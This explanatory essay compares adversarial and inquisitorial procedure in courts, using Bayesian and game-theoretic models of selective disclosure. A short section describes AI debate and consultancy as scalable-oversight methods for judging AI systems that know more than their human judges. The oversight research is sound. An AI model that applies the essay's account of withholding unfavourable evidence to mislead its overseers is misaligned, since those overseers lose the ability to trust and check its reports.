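# Two informed partisans and a neutral judge: adversarial procedure in courts and in AI evaluation

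## What does an adversarial procedure ask of the parties and the judge?

In an adversarial procedure, the opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a neutral, largely passive judge decides between them. Courts in the United States and the United Kingdom work roughly this way. In an inquisitorial procedure, which lawyers associate with continental countries such as Germany and France, the neutral decision-maker (or an official acting for the decision-maker) investigates the facts and then decides. Lawyers have long argued over which procedure is better at finding the truth. Economists later modeled the question mathematically, and since 2018 AI researchers have been trying out a version of the adversarial procedure on AI systems that may know more than the people checking them.

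A party is someone with a stake in the decision. An advocate argues one party's side and gains when that side wins. The judge is whoever decides, which can be a jury.

### An ordinary civil trial

When a patient sues her doctor for careless treatment, she knows what she told him and how she has felt since. The doctor knows what he saw, considered and did, and his practice holds the notes. Between them they know most of what anyone could know about the case. She wants damages, and he wants to pay nothing and protect his reputation. The judge has no stake in the outcome, was not in the consulting room and probably has no medical training.

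In an American court, the parties' lawyers are responsible for closing that gap. Before the trial, each side can demand documents and answers from the other, in a stage called discovery. Each side then picks its own witnesses, finds its own medical expert and questions them in front of the judge or jury. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines them.

The German comparative lawyer Kötz (2003), in *Civil Justice Systems in Europe and the United States*, traces much of this to the jury. A court cannot keep dismissing and recalling a jury over a long period, so the trial has to run as one continuous event, and the lawyers have to find out beforehand everything that might come up. By the time the trial opens, they typically understand the case better than the judge, who has seen little beyond the complaint and the other papers on file. So the judge knows less partly because of the procedure.

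The judge's passivity is also a matter of principle. England has almost given up civil juries, yet the judge Lord Denning warned in 1957 that a judge who questions witnesses "drops the mantle of the judge, and assumes the robe of an advocate". On this view, the judge should keep order, listen and decide, and leave the search for evidence to the parties, who have a reason to pursue it.

### The same dispute in Germany

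According to Kötz, an American lawyer who walked into a German civil court would think it was a business meeting. The court invites the witness to tell the story without much interruption, then asks questions to test it and fill it out. The lawyers follow up, usually briefly, since a long examination might imply that the judge had not done the job properly. The judge pauses now and then to dictate a summary, which takes the place of a verbatim transcript, and the clerk reads it back at the end so that the witness and the lawyers can suggest corrections. The court chooses the medical expert after consulting the parties, so the parties don't normally present opposing experts.

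Wolf's *Legal Evidence in Germany* reproduces the relevant parts of the German Code of Civil Procedure in English. Under section 396, the court draws out the witness's account and asks further questions where necessary. Under section 404, the court chooses the experts, but if the parties agree on particular people, the court must accept them and may only limit their number.

In civil cases, the parties still allege the facts and name the witnesses. Kötz therefore considers it "downright wrong" to call the procedure inquisitorial, although it looks that way and common-law lawyers often use the word. If the doctor alleges that he warned the patient about a side effect and she does not challenge it, the judge must treat the warning as established, whatever the judge privately believes. German lawyers call the result "formal truth", meaning the best account that the parties' own material supports.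 Criminal courts instead seek "material truth", and a judge there may question a confession and bring in independent evidence.

Kötz perhaps goes a little too far in denying the civil judge any power to introduce independent evidence. In the text that Wolf reproduces, section 144 allows the court to order an inspection or an expert report, and to require a party or a third party to produce an object for that purpose. Section 448 allows it to examine the parties without a request from either side when the other evidence leaves it undecided. But these powers supplement a case that the parties have built.

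Real legal systems mix the two procedures. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a spectrum of ways to divide power between judge and parties, with no legal system at either end. Cavallini and Cirillo (2024) likewise argue that the adversarial and inquisitorial forms of civil procedure are not mutually exclusive. Purer inquisitors are easier to find outside the courts. Wang and colleagues studied how communities on the chat platform Discord handle harassment reports, drawing on earlier research and on interviews with a small sample of five moderators and seven users. In most of these communities the moderators, who are largely volunteers, lead the search for evidence, decide whom to contact and then rule on the report. A German civil judge, by contrast, has to wait for the parties to name a witness.

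### What the judge can check, and what the judge believes

Evidence is verifiable when the judge can check it, so a party can withhold it but cannot fake it. When evidence is unverifiable, the judge has only the party's word. Wang and colleagues give examples of both from online disputes. A screenshot of a private chat is unverifiable because a user can forge one by copying somebody else's name and picture. A message becomes verifiable if the platform forwards it and confirms that it is authentic.

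Whether evidence is verifiable depends on the judge's means of checking it as much as on the evidence itself. A judge can verify a dated entry in the doctor's notes if an outside system logs every change, but not if the doctor can rewrite the entry undetected. Verified evidence can still be incomplete, because a party can produce a genuine message and leave out the reply that changes its meaning.

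Evidence matters to the judge because it changes how probable a claim looks. The judge's prior belief is that probability before a piece of evidence comes in, and the updated belief is the probability afterwards. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), blood at a crime scene matches the defendant's, and 5% of people with no connection to the crime would match by coincidence. Suppose the prior belief that the blood is his was 1%. Out of 10,000 such defendants, 100 would be the source and all would match. Of the other 9,900, about 495 would match by chance. The updated belief is therefore 100 out of 595, or about 17%.

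The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest to write in odds:

updated odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the blood example it is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20, so prior odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99. People often conclude from "5% would match by coincidence" that "it is 95% certain that the blood is his". Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, and a prosecutor has little incentive to correct it.

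That example leaves out the fact that a party in an adversarial trial chooses which evidence to present, and that the judge knows this. Economists analyse such situations by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant gains by changing only their own. If each side in a lawsuit does better with a hired expert whatever the other side does, both hiring experts is an equilibrium, even if both sides would prefer that neither paid for one. An equilibrium can be wasteful or unfair, and it need not lead to the truth.

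### Who loses when the judge is unsure

A court must decide a case even if the judge is still in doubt, and two rules determine how. The burden of proof determines which side loses when neither has proved its case. If a patient sues a doctor for carelessness and the judge cannot tell whether the doctor was careless, the patient loses. The standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before the judge accepts it. In an American civil case, it is usually enough that the claim is more likely true than false, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

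One way to derive a standard of proof is from the cost of mistakes. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, given the evidence. Let C1 be the cost of accepting a false claim and C2 the cost of rejecting a true one. Accepting the claim is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) × C1. Rejecting it is a mistake with probability p, which gives an expected cost of p × C2. Accepting is at least as good as rejecting when (1 − p) × C1 is no greater than p × C2, and this rearranges to

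p ≥ C1 / (C1 + C2)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. This is a natural assumption in a private dispute over money, where wrongly paying a dollar is about as bad as wrongly withholding one. If accepting a false claim is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one, as many people would say of convicting an innocent person, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the probability of guilt is 0.8, convicting then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and acquitting only 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the judge should acquit even though the defendant is probably guilty.

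The burden of proof matters more as the standard of proof rises. If the standard is a probability of 0.5, the burden decides only exact ties. At 0.9, the side with the burden loses whether its case is nearly hopeless or supported by quite strong suspicion.

The formula is a useful benchmark, though courts do not compute it and legal scholars dispute it. It leaves out the benefits of correct decisions and covers only the case at hand. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow proposed in 2012 that the threshold be set by its effect on behaviour in general, because requiring stronger evidence also makes it easier to get away with harmful acts (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Legal Concept of Evidence*).

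German practice also fits the formula awkwardly. According to the European e-Justice Portal, the European Union's public guide to national courts, even a high degree of probability is not enough to prove a fact in a German civil case. The judge needs a practical certainty that silences remaining doubt, without necessarily ruling it out. Under the formula, this would mean that a wrongful award is much worse than a wrongful refusal, which is hard to believe of an ordinary debt. Perhaps German judges mean something by "proved" that a probability does not capture. There is an exception for interim relief, a provisional order pending the full decision, where a preponderant probability is enough. This fits the formula better, since a mistaken provisional order is presumably easier to undo.

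A well-known puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the same point. A bus runs down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind and the only witness. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town, so the probability that one of its buses hit her is 0.8. That is well above 0.5, but most people are reluctant to make the company pay on that figure alone. One reply is that the judge should lower the probability because a plaintiff with a good case would normally have found more evidence. The judge would then be weighing the evidence Mrs Brown failed to bring as well as the evidence she brought, which makes sense only because gathering evidence was her job.

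### The people who know and the person who decides

A threshold is of little use to a judge who has seen only the misleading part of the evidence. The basic difficulty is that the parties know the most about the case but are the least trustworthy, because they have the most to gain from shading what they report. The judge can be trusted because he or she has no stake in the outcome, but knows the least about the case.

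Kötz served as a court-appointed expert on foreign law in Germany and as a party's expert on German law before the High Court in London. In the German cases he felt like the court's partner. In London he was bothered less by cross-examination than by the temptation to join the client's team, hiding his doubts and playing up the strong points. He could always tell himself that the other side would hire an expert too and that the truth would come out in the end. One man's recollection proves little about experts in general, but Kötz presumably brought the same honesty and training to both roles, which suggests that the temptation came from being hired by a party.

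A legal system can have the neutral judge learn more, or it can let the partisans argue in the hope that each will expose the flaws in the other's case. German and American civil courts do both, in different proportions.

### The same arrangement with AI systems

The same difficulty arises when people try to check an AI system that knows more than they do. Scalable oversight is AI researchers' term for methods that let weaker supervisors judge the work of more capable AI systems.

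*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes one such method, AI debate. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each system learns in training to maximise its chance of winning. (Some researchers also use "debate" for a different method, in which several models discuss a question and then vote.) The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as a question for experiment. The paper also notes that debate is useless where the decisive evidence cannot be verified. For example, if nobody ever reveals a tossed coin, two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether it landed heads.

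To test whether the opponent adds anything, researchers need a comparison without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) uses consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer before the judge. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so the judge cannot simply trust the consultant. The questions concern a short story that the experts can read and the judge cannot. Experts may quote brief passages, which the software marks as verbatim, and everything else they write is argument that the judge can accept or reject. As with evidence in court, the judge can verify the quotations, but experts may leave out passages that hurt their case.

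The patient and the doctor are already in a dispute when they come to court, whereas the designers of AI debate have always had to create the rivalry by choosing what to reward.

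## How can a judge learn the truth from parties who show only favourable evidence?

A maker runs ten tests on a product, which passes three and fails seven. The maker gives the judge the three passing reports and does not mention the seven failures. All three reports are genuine, so the judge can check everything in them and still be misled about the product.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between interested parties with verifiable evidence brings out all the relevant information, as conventional wisdom holds. They found that one biased party is sometimes enough and two are sometimes too few, depending on what the judge knows and how far the parties' interests conflict.

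Suppose the product is either reliable and passes each test with probability 0.9, or unreliable and passes each with probability 0.3. The judge starts with even odds. By Bayes' theorem, each pass multiplies the odds of reliability by 0.9/0.3, or 3, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. Three passes alone give odds of 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. Adding the seven failures lowers the odds to 27/823,543, or about 1 to 30,500.

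### A judge who knows about all ten tests

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, a party can be vague but cannot lie. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) summarises the model as letting a party create uncertainty only by naming a set of possibilities that includes the true one. For example, if the maker shows three passes and withholds the other seven results, it proves only that the number of passes is between three and ten.

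Sceptical inference means assuming the possibility in that range that is worst for the party, which here is exactly three. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) illustrates the rule with a food label. A sceptical buyer who reads "not more than 30% fat" assumes the food is exactly 30% fat.

In equilibrium, the judge is right to assume that every test the maker doesn't report was a failure, though this can look unfair to the maker. Suppose the maker gains from each additional pass the judge believes in, perhaps because the damages shrink. A maker with three passes in ten tests cannot show a fourth, and would do worse by showing two. So it shows three, and the judge correctly concludes that the other seven tests were failures. The same reasoning works for any number of passes, so the judge learns the full result from one biased party without seeing any failing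 reports.

A more lenient judge would have trouble staying lenient. If the judge treated silence as a sign of average results, a maker with ten passes would prove all ten to avoid being taken for average. Only makers with nine or fewer passes could then be silent, so the judge would infer worse results from silence, and a maker with nine passes would have a reason to prove nine. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues down to makers with no passes.

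For this to work, the judge has to know that there were ten tests, that the maker has all the results, and what the maker wants. If the maker were trying to blame a supplier for a bad product, the missing reports would more likely be passes.

A judge who can only say yes or no may clear products that a fully informed judge would reject. With the numbers above, and with both kinds of mistake equally bad, a judge who saw every result would clear the product if it passed at least seven tests. But suppose every maker with three or more passes shows exactly three. Almost all reliable products have at least three passes, and so do about 62% of unreliable ones. A judge who understands this will put the probability of reliability at about 62% and clear the product. Makers with nine passes have no reason to show more, since their products are cleared anyway. This is an equilibrium in which a product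 with seven failures is cleared even though the judge has reasoned correctly. The judge could avoid this by insisting on seven passes from the start, so the outcome depends on how many passes the makers expect the judge to demand.

### A judge who does not know what to ask for

A naive judge treats the three passes as a fair sample and arrives at 96%. Knowing that there were ten tests does not help her if she never asks why seven reports are missing. The textbook's version of the game has an equilibrium in which a seller facing a naive buyer makes vague claims, because vagueness no longer puts the seller at a disadvantage.

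A sophisticated judge who doesn't know about the other tests is not much better off. She may well suspect the maker is hiding something, but she doesn't know how much. If she assumes there were ten tests, she reaches the right answer here but wrongly condemns another maker who ran three and passed them all. If she assumes a hundred, she condemns nearly every maker. General distrust of the maker isn't enough for sceptical inference, because she also needs a list of what the maker could have shown.

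Adding another party does not necessarily solve this problem. A shop that earns money from the product would pick the same three reports as the maker. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between parties is not generally enough for the judge to learn the truth when the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

### A rival who has the failures

Now suppose a competitor has copies of all ten reports and wants the judge to find the product unreliable. It shows her the seven failures. The judge, who may not have known these tests existed, checks the reports and combines them with the three passes. She reaches odds of about 1 to 30,500 without having to guess at anybody's motives.

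Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can reduce or even eliminate the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication if the parties' interests are "sufficiently opposed". *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) gives an exact condition of this kind for a choice between two decisions. Both parties know the facts and can prove them at no cost, and two things hold:

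- Whenever the facts make "yes" the right decision for the judge, party 1 also prefers "yes".
- Whenever the facts make "no" the right decision for the judge, party 2 also prefers "no".

The judge then makes the right decision in every equilibrium, leaving aside exact ties. If an equilibrium sometimes produced "yes" when the right decision was "no", party 2 would prefer "no" and could get it by proving the facts. Party 2 would therefore gain by changing its strategy, which is impossible in an equilibrium. The same argument rules out a wrong "no", since party 1 could gain by proving the facts.

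This also solves the earlier yes-or-no problem. When only the maker is present, the judge can make mistakes in cases where the maker wants a "yes" but she would want a "no" if she knew the facts. The product with three passes is one of those cases. A rival who had the reports would end the arrangement in which every maker shows three.

The parties can meet this condition without being complete enemies. They may both want the right decision in some cases, but they must never both want the same wrong one. Suppose the seven failures came from a battery that the competitor also uses. The competitor might then prefer to keep quiet, and a judge who relied on the two companies' rivalry would miss the defect. Milgrom and Roberts find that when the parties' interests are not opposed enough, the judge may need both competition and scepticism.

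Only one party needs to be forthcoming in any given case. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021), crediting Milgrom and Roberts, describes an equilibrium in which, whatever the facts are, at least one of two parties discloses them truthfully. Which party does so depends on whom the facts favour.

Milgrom and Roberts show that competition can also lead the judge to the right decision when she is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. If she wants to maximise their total welfare, a wrong decision gives a lower total than the right one, so at least one party is worse off under it and has a reason to produce the evidence against it.

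A judge may be able to learn the truth even when the parties cannot fully prove it. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied parties who speak in sequence and can prove only some of their claims. They found that surprisingly little provability is needed when the judge knows only that the parties have conflicting preferences. This makes the theory more useful for real disputes, where hardly anyone can prove the whole truth. But a rival cannot show the failing reports if it has never obtained them.

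### When silence may be innocent

So far the judge has been able to treat a missing report as a hidden one. Often she can't, because the maker may have run only three tests. A maker can prove that it ran a test by producing the report, but it has no similar way to prove that it ran no others.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, build this doubt into their model. Each party has evidence with probability p, and a party without evidence cannot prove that it has none. If F is the probability that a party's evidence, when it has some, is bad enough to hide, then the probability that a silent party is innocent is

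(1 − p) / (1 − p + pF)

When a party stays silent, the judge's belief is a weighted average of her prior belief and what she would believe if she knew the party was hiding something. The weight on her prior is the probability, given the silence, that the party is hiding nothing. Silence still counts against the party, but unravelling stops short of full disclosure.

The ten tests show how much this can matter. Suppose the judge thinks the maker is equally likely to have run three tests or ten, and the maker wants her to be as confident as possible that the product is reliable. A maker that ran ten tests and got three to six passes will show only three of them, because showing a fourth would reveal that it ran ten tests. A maker with seven or more passes will show them all. A judge who sees exactly three passes should therefore put the probability that the product is reliable at about 54%.

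That figure is far too high for the maker with seven failures, whose full record puts the probability that its product is reliable close to zero. It is far too low for a maker who ran only three tests and passed them all, for whom the probability is 96%. Under the usual American civil standard, either maker would narrowly persuade the judge that its product is reliable.

If the judge becomes 90% sure that the maker ran ten tests, the figure drops to about 13%. A maker with six passes then does better to show all six, which gives a probability of about 23%. Kartik and colleagues prove a more general version of this for a single party: the more likely it is to have evidence, the more it discloses. So even imperfect information about which tests took place can help the judge, since it makes innocent explanations for silence less plausible. (The economist Hyun Song Shin used a similar reading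 of silence to decide which side should bear the burden of proof.)

### Do equal and opposite biases cancel?

The two sides' biases cancel only if they are equally large. If one lawyer makes the odds look ten times better than they are, the judge ends up with the right odds only if the other makes them look ten times worse. People often defend partisan advocacy by saying that the biases cancel, but it is hard to see what would make them equal.

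Two equally selective parties can still mislead the judge. Suppose a product passed nine tests and failed one, and each side shows a single report. The judge sees one pass and one failure. If she takes them at face value, the odds that the product is reliable are 3 × 1/7, a probability of 30%. The full record gives odds of about 2,800 to 1 in the product's favour. In the earlier example, the maker and the competitor led the judge to the truth because together they produced the whole record, regardless of how biased each was.

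Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, offer a much better argument for cancellation. In their model of a civil trial, the parties pay to produce statistical evidence and then present a selection of it. The jury has biased prior beliefs and naively treats the selection as a random sample. Froeb and Kobayashi find that the jury still makes the decision it would make with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

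A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose either side can run as many tests as it likes, at a cost of c each, and the product passes a share p of them. The maker shows only its A passes, and the opponent shows only its B failures. The jury naively estimates the pass rate as A/(A + B). The maker needs 1/p tests on average to get a pass, so each pass costs it c/p on average. Likewise, each failure costs the opponent c/(1 − p) on average.

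Let S be the amount of money that depends on the jury's estimate. Each side keeps testing until one more favourable result is worth only what it costs:

maker: S × B/(A + B)² = c/p

opponent: S × A/(A + B)² = c/(1 − p)

Dividing the opponent's equation by the maker's gives A/B = p/(1 − p), so the jury's estimate is exactly p. If the true pass rate is 30%, the jury sees three passes for every seven failures. Neither side shows a fair sample, but failures are easier to find than passes when the product is bad, so the opponent finds more failures than the maker finds passes.

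The same mechanism can correct a jury's bias. Suppose the stakes are just large enough that the two sides would show an unbiased jury three passes and seven failures. If the jury instead starts as though it had already seen two passes, the maker needs to produce only one more. The opponent still produces seven failures, and the jury still estimates 30%.

But the maker cannot produce fewer than zero passes. If the jury starts out as though it had already seen five passes, the maker produces none and the opponent produces about eight failures. The jury's estimate is then about 39%, so some of the bias remains. This is why the condition that both litigants produce evidence is important.

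This calculation also depends on equal costs. If a test costs the opponent twice as much as it costs the maker, the jury sees only three and a half failures for every three passes, and an unbiased but naive jury puts the pass rate at 46%. The imbalance in the evidence then partly reflects the difference in costs, which a naive jury cannot detect.

Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, accept that spending at trial tends to eliminate the sort of bias that Froeb and Kobayashi describe. Their main objection is that plaintiffs choose whether to sue, and defendants whether to fight, before anyone spends money on evidence. Farmer and Pecorino find that, once these choices are included, strong jury priors lower the quality of the cases that plaintiffs file and defendants defend. For example, a patient with a good claim may not sue if she expects a hostile jury, so she never presents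 the evidence that could have corrected the jury's bias.

Farmer and Pecorino also examine another form of jury bias and find that it generally does affect the outcome. In the calculation above, for example, if the jury counts each pass as half a pass, the two sides still show passes and failures in the ratio of three to seven, but the estimate falls from 30% to about 18%. The maker has no incentive to show more passes to make up the difference, because the jury would halve those too.

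They also find that the English rule, under which the loser pays the winner's legal costs, may worsen the effects of a strong jury bias. This makes sense if the prospect of paying the other side's bill further discourages litigants who already expect to lose before a hostile jury.

Froeb and Kobayashi are right, then, that a naive and biased jury is less of a problem than it first appears. But their result depends on both sides continuing to look for evidence, and on the truth affecting how easily each side finds it. Explaining the result only as equal and opposite biases leaves out both conditions.

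### When a second party leaves the judge worse off

Kartik and colleagues show that hearing another party can leave even a sophisticated judge worse off when disclosure is costly, as it is when a party has to pay an expert to certify its evidence. The judge can always discount what the additional party tells her, but its presence can make the original party less willing to speak.

Suppose the maker's private evidence implies that its product is 60% likely to be reliable, and the judge will estimate 50% if the maker says nothing. Disclosing the evidence would raise the judge's estimate by ten percentage points, so the maker will disclose it if doing so costs the equivalent of nine points.

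If a competitor may also have independent evidence, the maker expects whatever the judge learns from the competitor to move her, on average, towards the maker's own belief of 60%. This holds even though the competitor wants her to think the product unreliable. She knows about that bias, so if the competitor shows her nothing bad, she takes that as mildly good news about the product. If the maker expects her to end up at 55% on average when it stays silent, disclosure now gains it only five points. That is less than the cost of disclosure, so the maker keeps its evidence to itself.

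The competitor reasons the same way about the maker. Kartik and colleagues prove that, with a cost of disclosure, neither party discloses more than it would in the judge's best equilibrium with that party alone, and each may disclose less. The judge gains a second source but may lose some of what the first would have told her. They report that the loss can exceed the gain even when the two parties have opposite biases, although the article does not print the numerical example. The theorem does not suggest that this is the normal result, and how often it happens in practice is an open question.

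The theorem also assumes that, given whether the product is reliable, the parties' pieces of evidence are independent of each other. This is reasonable when two companies run separate tests, but not when the competitor has copies of the maker's own ten reports. Kartik and colleagues note that some of their conclusions change when both parties hold the same evidence.

When disclosure has no cost, the problem disappears from their model. Each party discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone, and the judge is strictly better off with two parties than with one. If some cost remains, however, reducing it does not always help her, because a party that expects its opponent to disclose more may disclose less itself.

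Penalties for *concealment* have a more dependable effect. The maker then hides its evidence only if silence leaves the judge with a better opinion of the product than the evidence supports. A second party could bring that opinion back down, so each party has more reason to disclose what it knows. Kartik and colleagues find that the judge always gains from an additional party in this case. Their example is the $70 million fine that the American road safety regulator imposed on Honda in January 2015, after it failed to report hundreds of death and injury claims over eleven years.

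## Why not appoint one neutral investigator instead?

A court could avoid much of the trouble with parties who present evidence selectively by having one neutral official look for evidence on both sides and then decide. This investigator would have no reason to hide seven failed tests, and nobody would have to pay for a second search. Anyone who defends adversarial procedure has to explain what is wrong with this idea.

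### An investigator who decides too early

The best-known objection comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who argued that an investigator soon sees a familiar pattern in the evidence and labels the case accordingly. The investigator is then struck by evidence that fits the label and pays less attention to evidence that doesn't. Fuller thought this could happen without prejudice or laziness, because investigators need some theory of what happened to decide which witness to call next, and they tend to adopt that theory as their conclusion.

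Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that a doctor was careless. A nurse's statement is three times as likely if he was careless as if he was careful. An entry in the notes and a laboratory result are each three times as likely if he was careful. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, the odds that he was careless become 3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%. The order of the evidence makes no difference.

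The order of the evidence matters a great deal if an investigator ignores whatever contradicts her first impression. She ends at 75% if she hears the nurse first, but at 10% if she reads the notes first, because she then ignores the nurse. Real investigators are presumably less stubborn, but any dependence on the order is a mistake.

Fuller's remedy was to have two lawyers argue for opposing interpretations, so that both stay open until the judge has heard everything. Each lawyer may be as stubborn as the bad investigator, but they argue for opposite sides and neither decides the case. Fuller thought a lone investigator would have to make the best case for the patient, then the best case for the doctor, and then judge between the two as if she had made neither.

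Psychologists later tested this claim in the laboratory. A judge who hears the patient's lawyer first might also form an early theory, so adversarial procedure may only partly solve the problem. The objection is also weaker against German civil courts than against an investigator working alone, because lawyers for both sides can raise whatever the judge has overlooked.

The legal scholar Geoffrey Hazard made a similar argument in 1978. According to *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002), Hazard thought that a judge who helps gather the evidence can hardly keep an open mind, and also lacks enough incentive to do the job properly.

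In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) argued that some decisions are unsuited to a judge and two sides. He defined adjudication as a process that guarantees the people affected a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments. The judge at a livestock fair is also impartial but need not listen to the farmers, so is not adjudicating in this sense. Fuller called a question polycentric when it has so many connected parts that this kind of participation stops making sense. In one of his examples, a Mrs Timken left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying which paintings each should get. A museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so there is no single issue for the museums to argue about. Fuller thought such problems need either a manager or an agreement between the people involved. Two advocates are useful only when the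 question can be put as a choice between their sides.

### Paying one person to search on both sides

Even a neutral investigator may not look hard enough for evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) shows how this can happen when her reward depends only on the decision. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993), which draws on Tirole's work with Dewatripont, contains an early version of the argument.

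Suppose a minister can favour coal, favour nuclear power or leave energy policy as it is. There may be evidence for coal and, independently, evidence for nuclear power. If the minister receives evidence for only one side, she favours that side. If she receives evidence for both or for neither, she leaves the policy as it is. Looking for evidence on one side costs an agent K and succeeds with probability x. For now, the agent cannot forge or hide evidence.

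The minister can see the evidence but cannot write a contract that pays for it because, according to Tirole, people often can't describe in advance the information they hope to receive. A client may pay a lawyer based on whether the case succeeds and how large the damages are, but not on how good the argument was. Tirole admits that this is an overstatement, because colleagues remember who made a good case, and that can help a career.

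Let w be the agent's reward if either coal or nuclear power wins. She gets nothing if the status quo stays, because otherwise she could earn a reward without looking for evidence. If she looks only for evidence in favour of coal, she earns w with probability x. Should she also look for evidence in favour of nuclear power?

The extra search helps her if the coal search fails and the nuclear search succeeds, which has probability x(1 − x). It hurts her if both succeed, which has probability x², because the two pieces of evidence cancel and she loses a reward she would otherwise have had. The extra search therefore raises her chance of a reward by x(1 − x) − x², or x(1 − 2x). She makes it only if

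x(1 − 2x)w ≥ K

Now suppose the minister hires two advocates, one for each side, and rewards an advocate only if her own side wins. An advocate who searches will win if she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, so she searches if

x(1 − x)w ≥ K

With x = 0.4 and K = 1, the single agent needs a reward of 12.5. She receives it with probability 0.48, so she expects to earn 6 for work that costs her 2. Each advocate needs a reward of about 4.17 and receives it with probability 0.24. Together they expect to earn 2, which just covers their costs.

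If the minister offers the single agent 10, she looks on only one side. One search gives her an expected profit of 0.4 × 10 − 1, or 3, while two give her 0.48 × 10 − 2, or 2.8. She stops after finding her first piece of evidence because she doesn't want to find equally good evidence for the other side, even though she has no bias towards coal or nuclear power.

The difference between the two arrangements depends heavily on how often searches succeed:

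| Chance that a search succeeds | Expected pay of one agent who searches both sides | Combined expected pay of two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.50 or more | No reward is enough | 2 |

When evidence is hard to find, two discoveries rarely cancel each other out, and one agent costs little more than two advocates. When a search succeeds half the time, the agent's second search is as likely to cancel a reward as to earn one. A legal system that leaves decision-makers little discretion is rigid, but it can delegate the search to an unbiased agent who reports truthfully. The economist Palumbo found that whether such a system is better also depends on how likely a search is to find anything.

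### What if the searchers can hide what they find?

If the single agent can throw evidence away, the minister can pay much less for both searches. The agent then has a reason to search a second time, because she can use the result if the first search fails and ignore it otherwise. With the same numbers, a reward of about 4.17 is enough to make her search on both sides, and she expects to earn about 2.67. But with probability 0.16 she finds evidence for both sides and hides one piece to avoid losing her reward. The minister then changes a policy that should have been left alone. Tirole says the agent wants to show that she has been busy and got things moving.

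Two advocates who can hide evidence may produce too little change, whereas a single agent who can hide it produces too much. An advocate looking for evidence for her own side may find evidence for the other. Tirole's examples are an environment ministry that discovers that pollution is expensive to curb, and an energy ministry that discovers that nuclear power will be expensive. Neither has a reason to publish the discovery. If the opposing ministry has found nothing, the status quo survives although somebody in the government knows of a good reason to change it.

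### When the search takes time

Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) found in *Sequential Advocacy* that the minister must also pay two advocates more than their work costs them if they search over two periods. If the nuclear advocate finds evidence in the first period and the coal advocate doesn't, the coal advocate can no longer win. She can at best find evidence that restores the status quo, and she won't look for it unless the minister also rewards her when the status quo stays. But then she will sometimes earn that reward without having found anything.

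A second search is also less likely to succeed, since the first one's failure suggests there may be nothing to find. Suppose evidence for each side exists with probability 0.8, and a search finds existing evidence half the time. The first search then succeeds with probability 0.4, but after a failure the second succeeds with probability about 0.33. If K is still 1, each advocate must be paid 3 when the status quo stays and 6 when her side wins. On average, she earns 1.4 more than her searches cost.

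Beniers and colleagues suggest that the advocates take turns. If the coal advocate finishes before the nuclear advocate begins, the minister can adjust the nuclear advocate's reward to what the coal advocate found. In the example, each advocate's expected surplus falls from 1.4 to 0.2, but the process takes four periods instead of two. Government budgets often follow this pattern, with spending ministries first arguing for more money and the finance ministry then looking for cuts. In a civil trial, the plaintiff also presents their case before the defendant does, though the lawyers have usually done most of their searching by then.

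### Does this apply to a judge on a salary?

The single agent's problem disappears if the minister can pay for evidence directly. A payment of K/x for each piece, or 2.5 in the first example, makes the agent search on both sides and just covers her costs. Tirole notes that one agent then works as well as two.

The case for advocates can hold even where somebody can measure the quality of the evidence. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper that allows contracts to reward the information provided as well as the decision, finds that partisan agents still cost less than impartial ones, especially when each argues for one side. This is probably because people who already want their side to win will do some of the work without pay. In the example with decision-based rewards, an advocate who personally valued victory at 2 would need about 2.17 in pay instead of 4.17.

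A German judge earns the same salary whether the patient or the doctor wins. She loses nothing by finding evidence that cancels what she has already found, so Dewatripont and Tirole's problem does not arise in its original form. But her only incentives to look for such evidence are professional duty and the hope of promotion. If duty is enough, she will search on both sides at no greater expense than two advocates would. If she is motivated by promotion, much depends on whether the people who promote judges can tell a thorough investigation from a quick one, and it is easier for them to see how many cases she has closed than whether she looked for one more witness.

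The argument applies somewhat better to people who get credit for results than to judges. Tirole uses it to explain why governments have a ministry of labour to defend wage earners and a ministry of industry to promote industry, instead of asking every ministry to pursue the general good.

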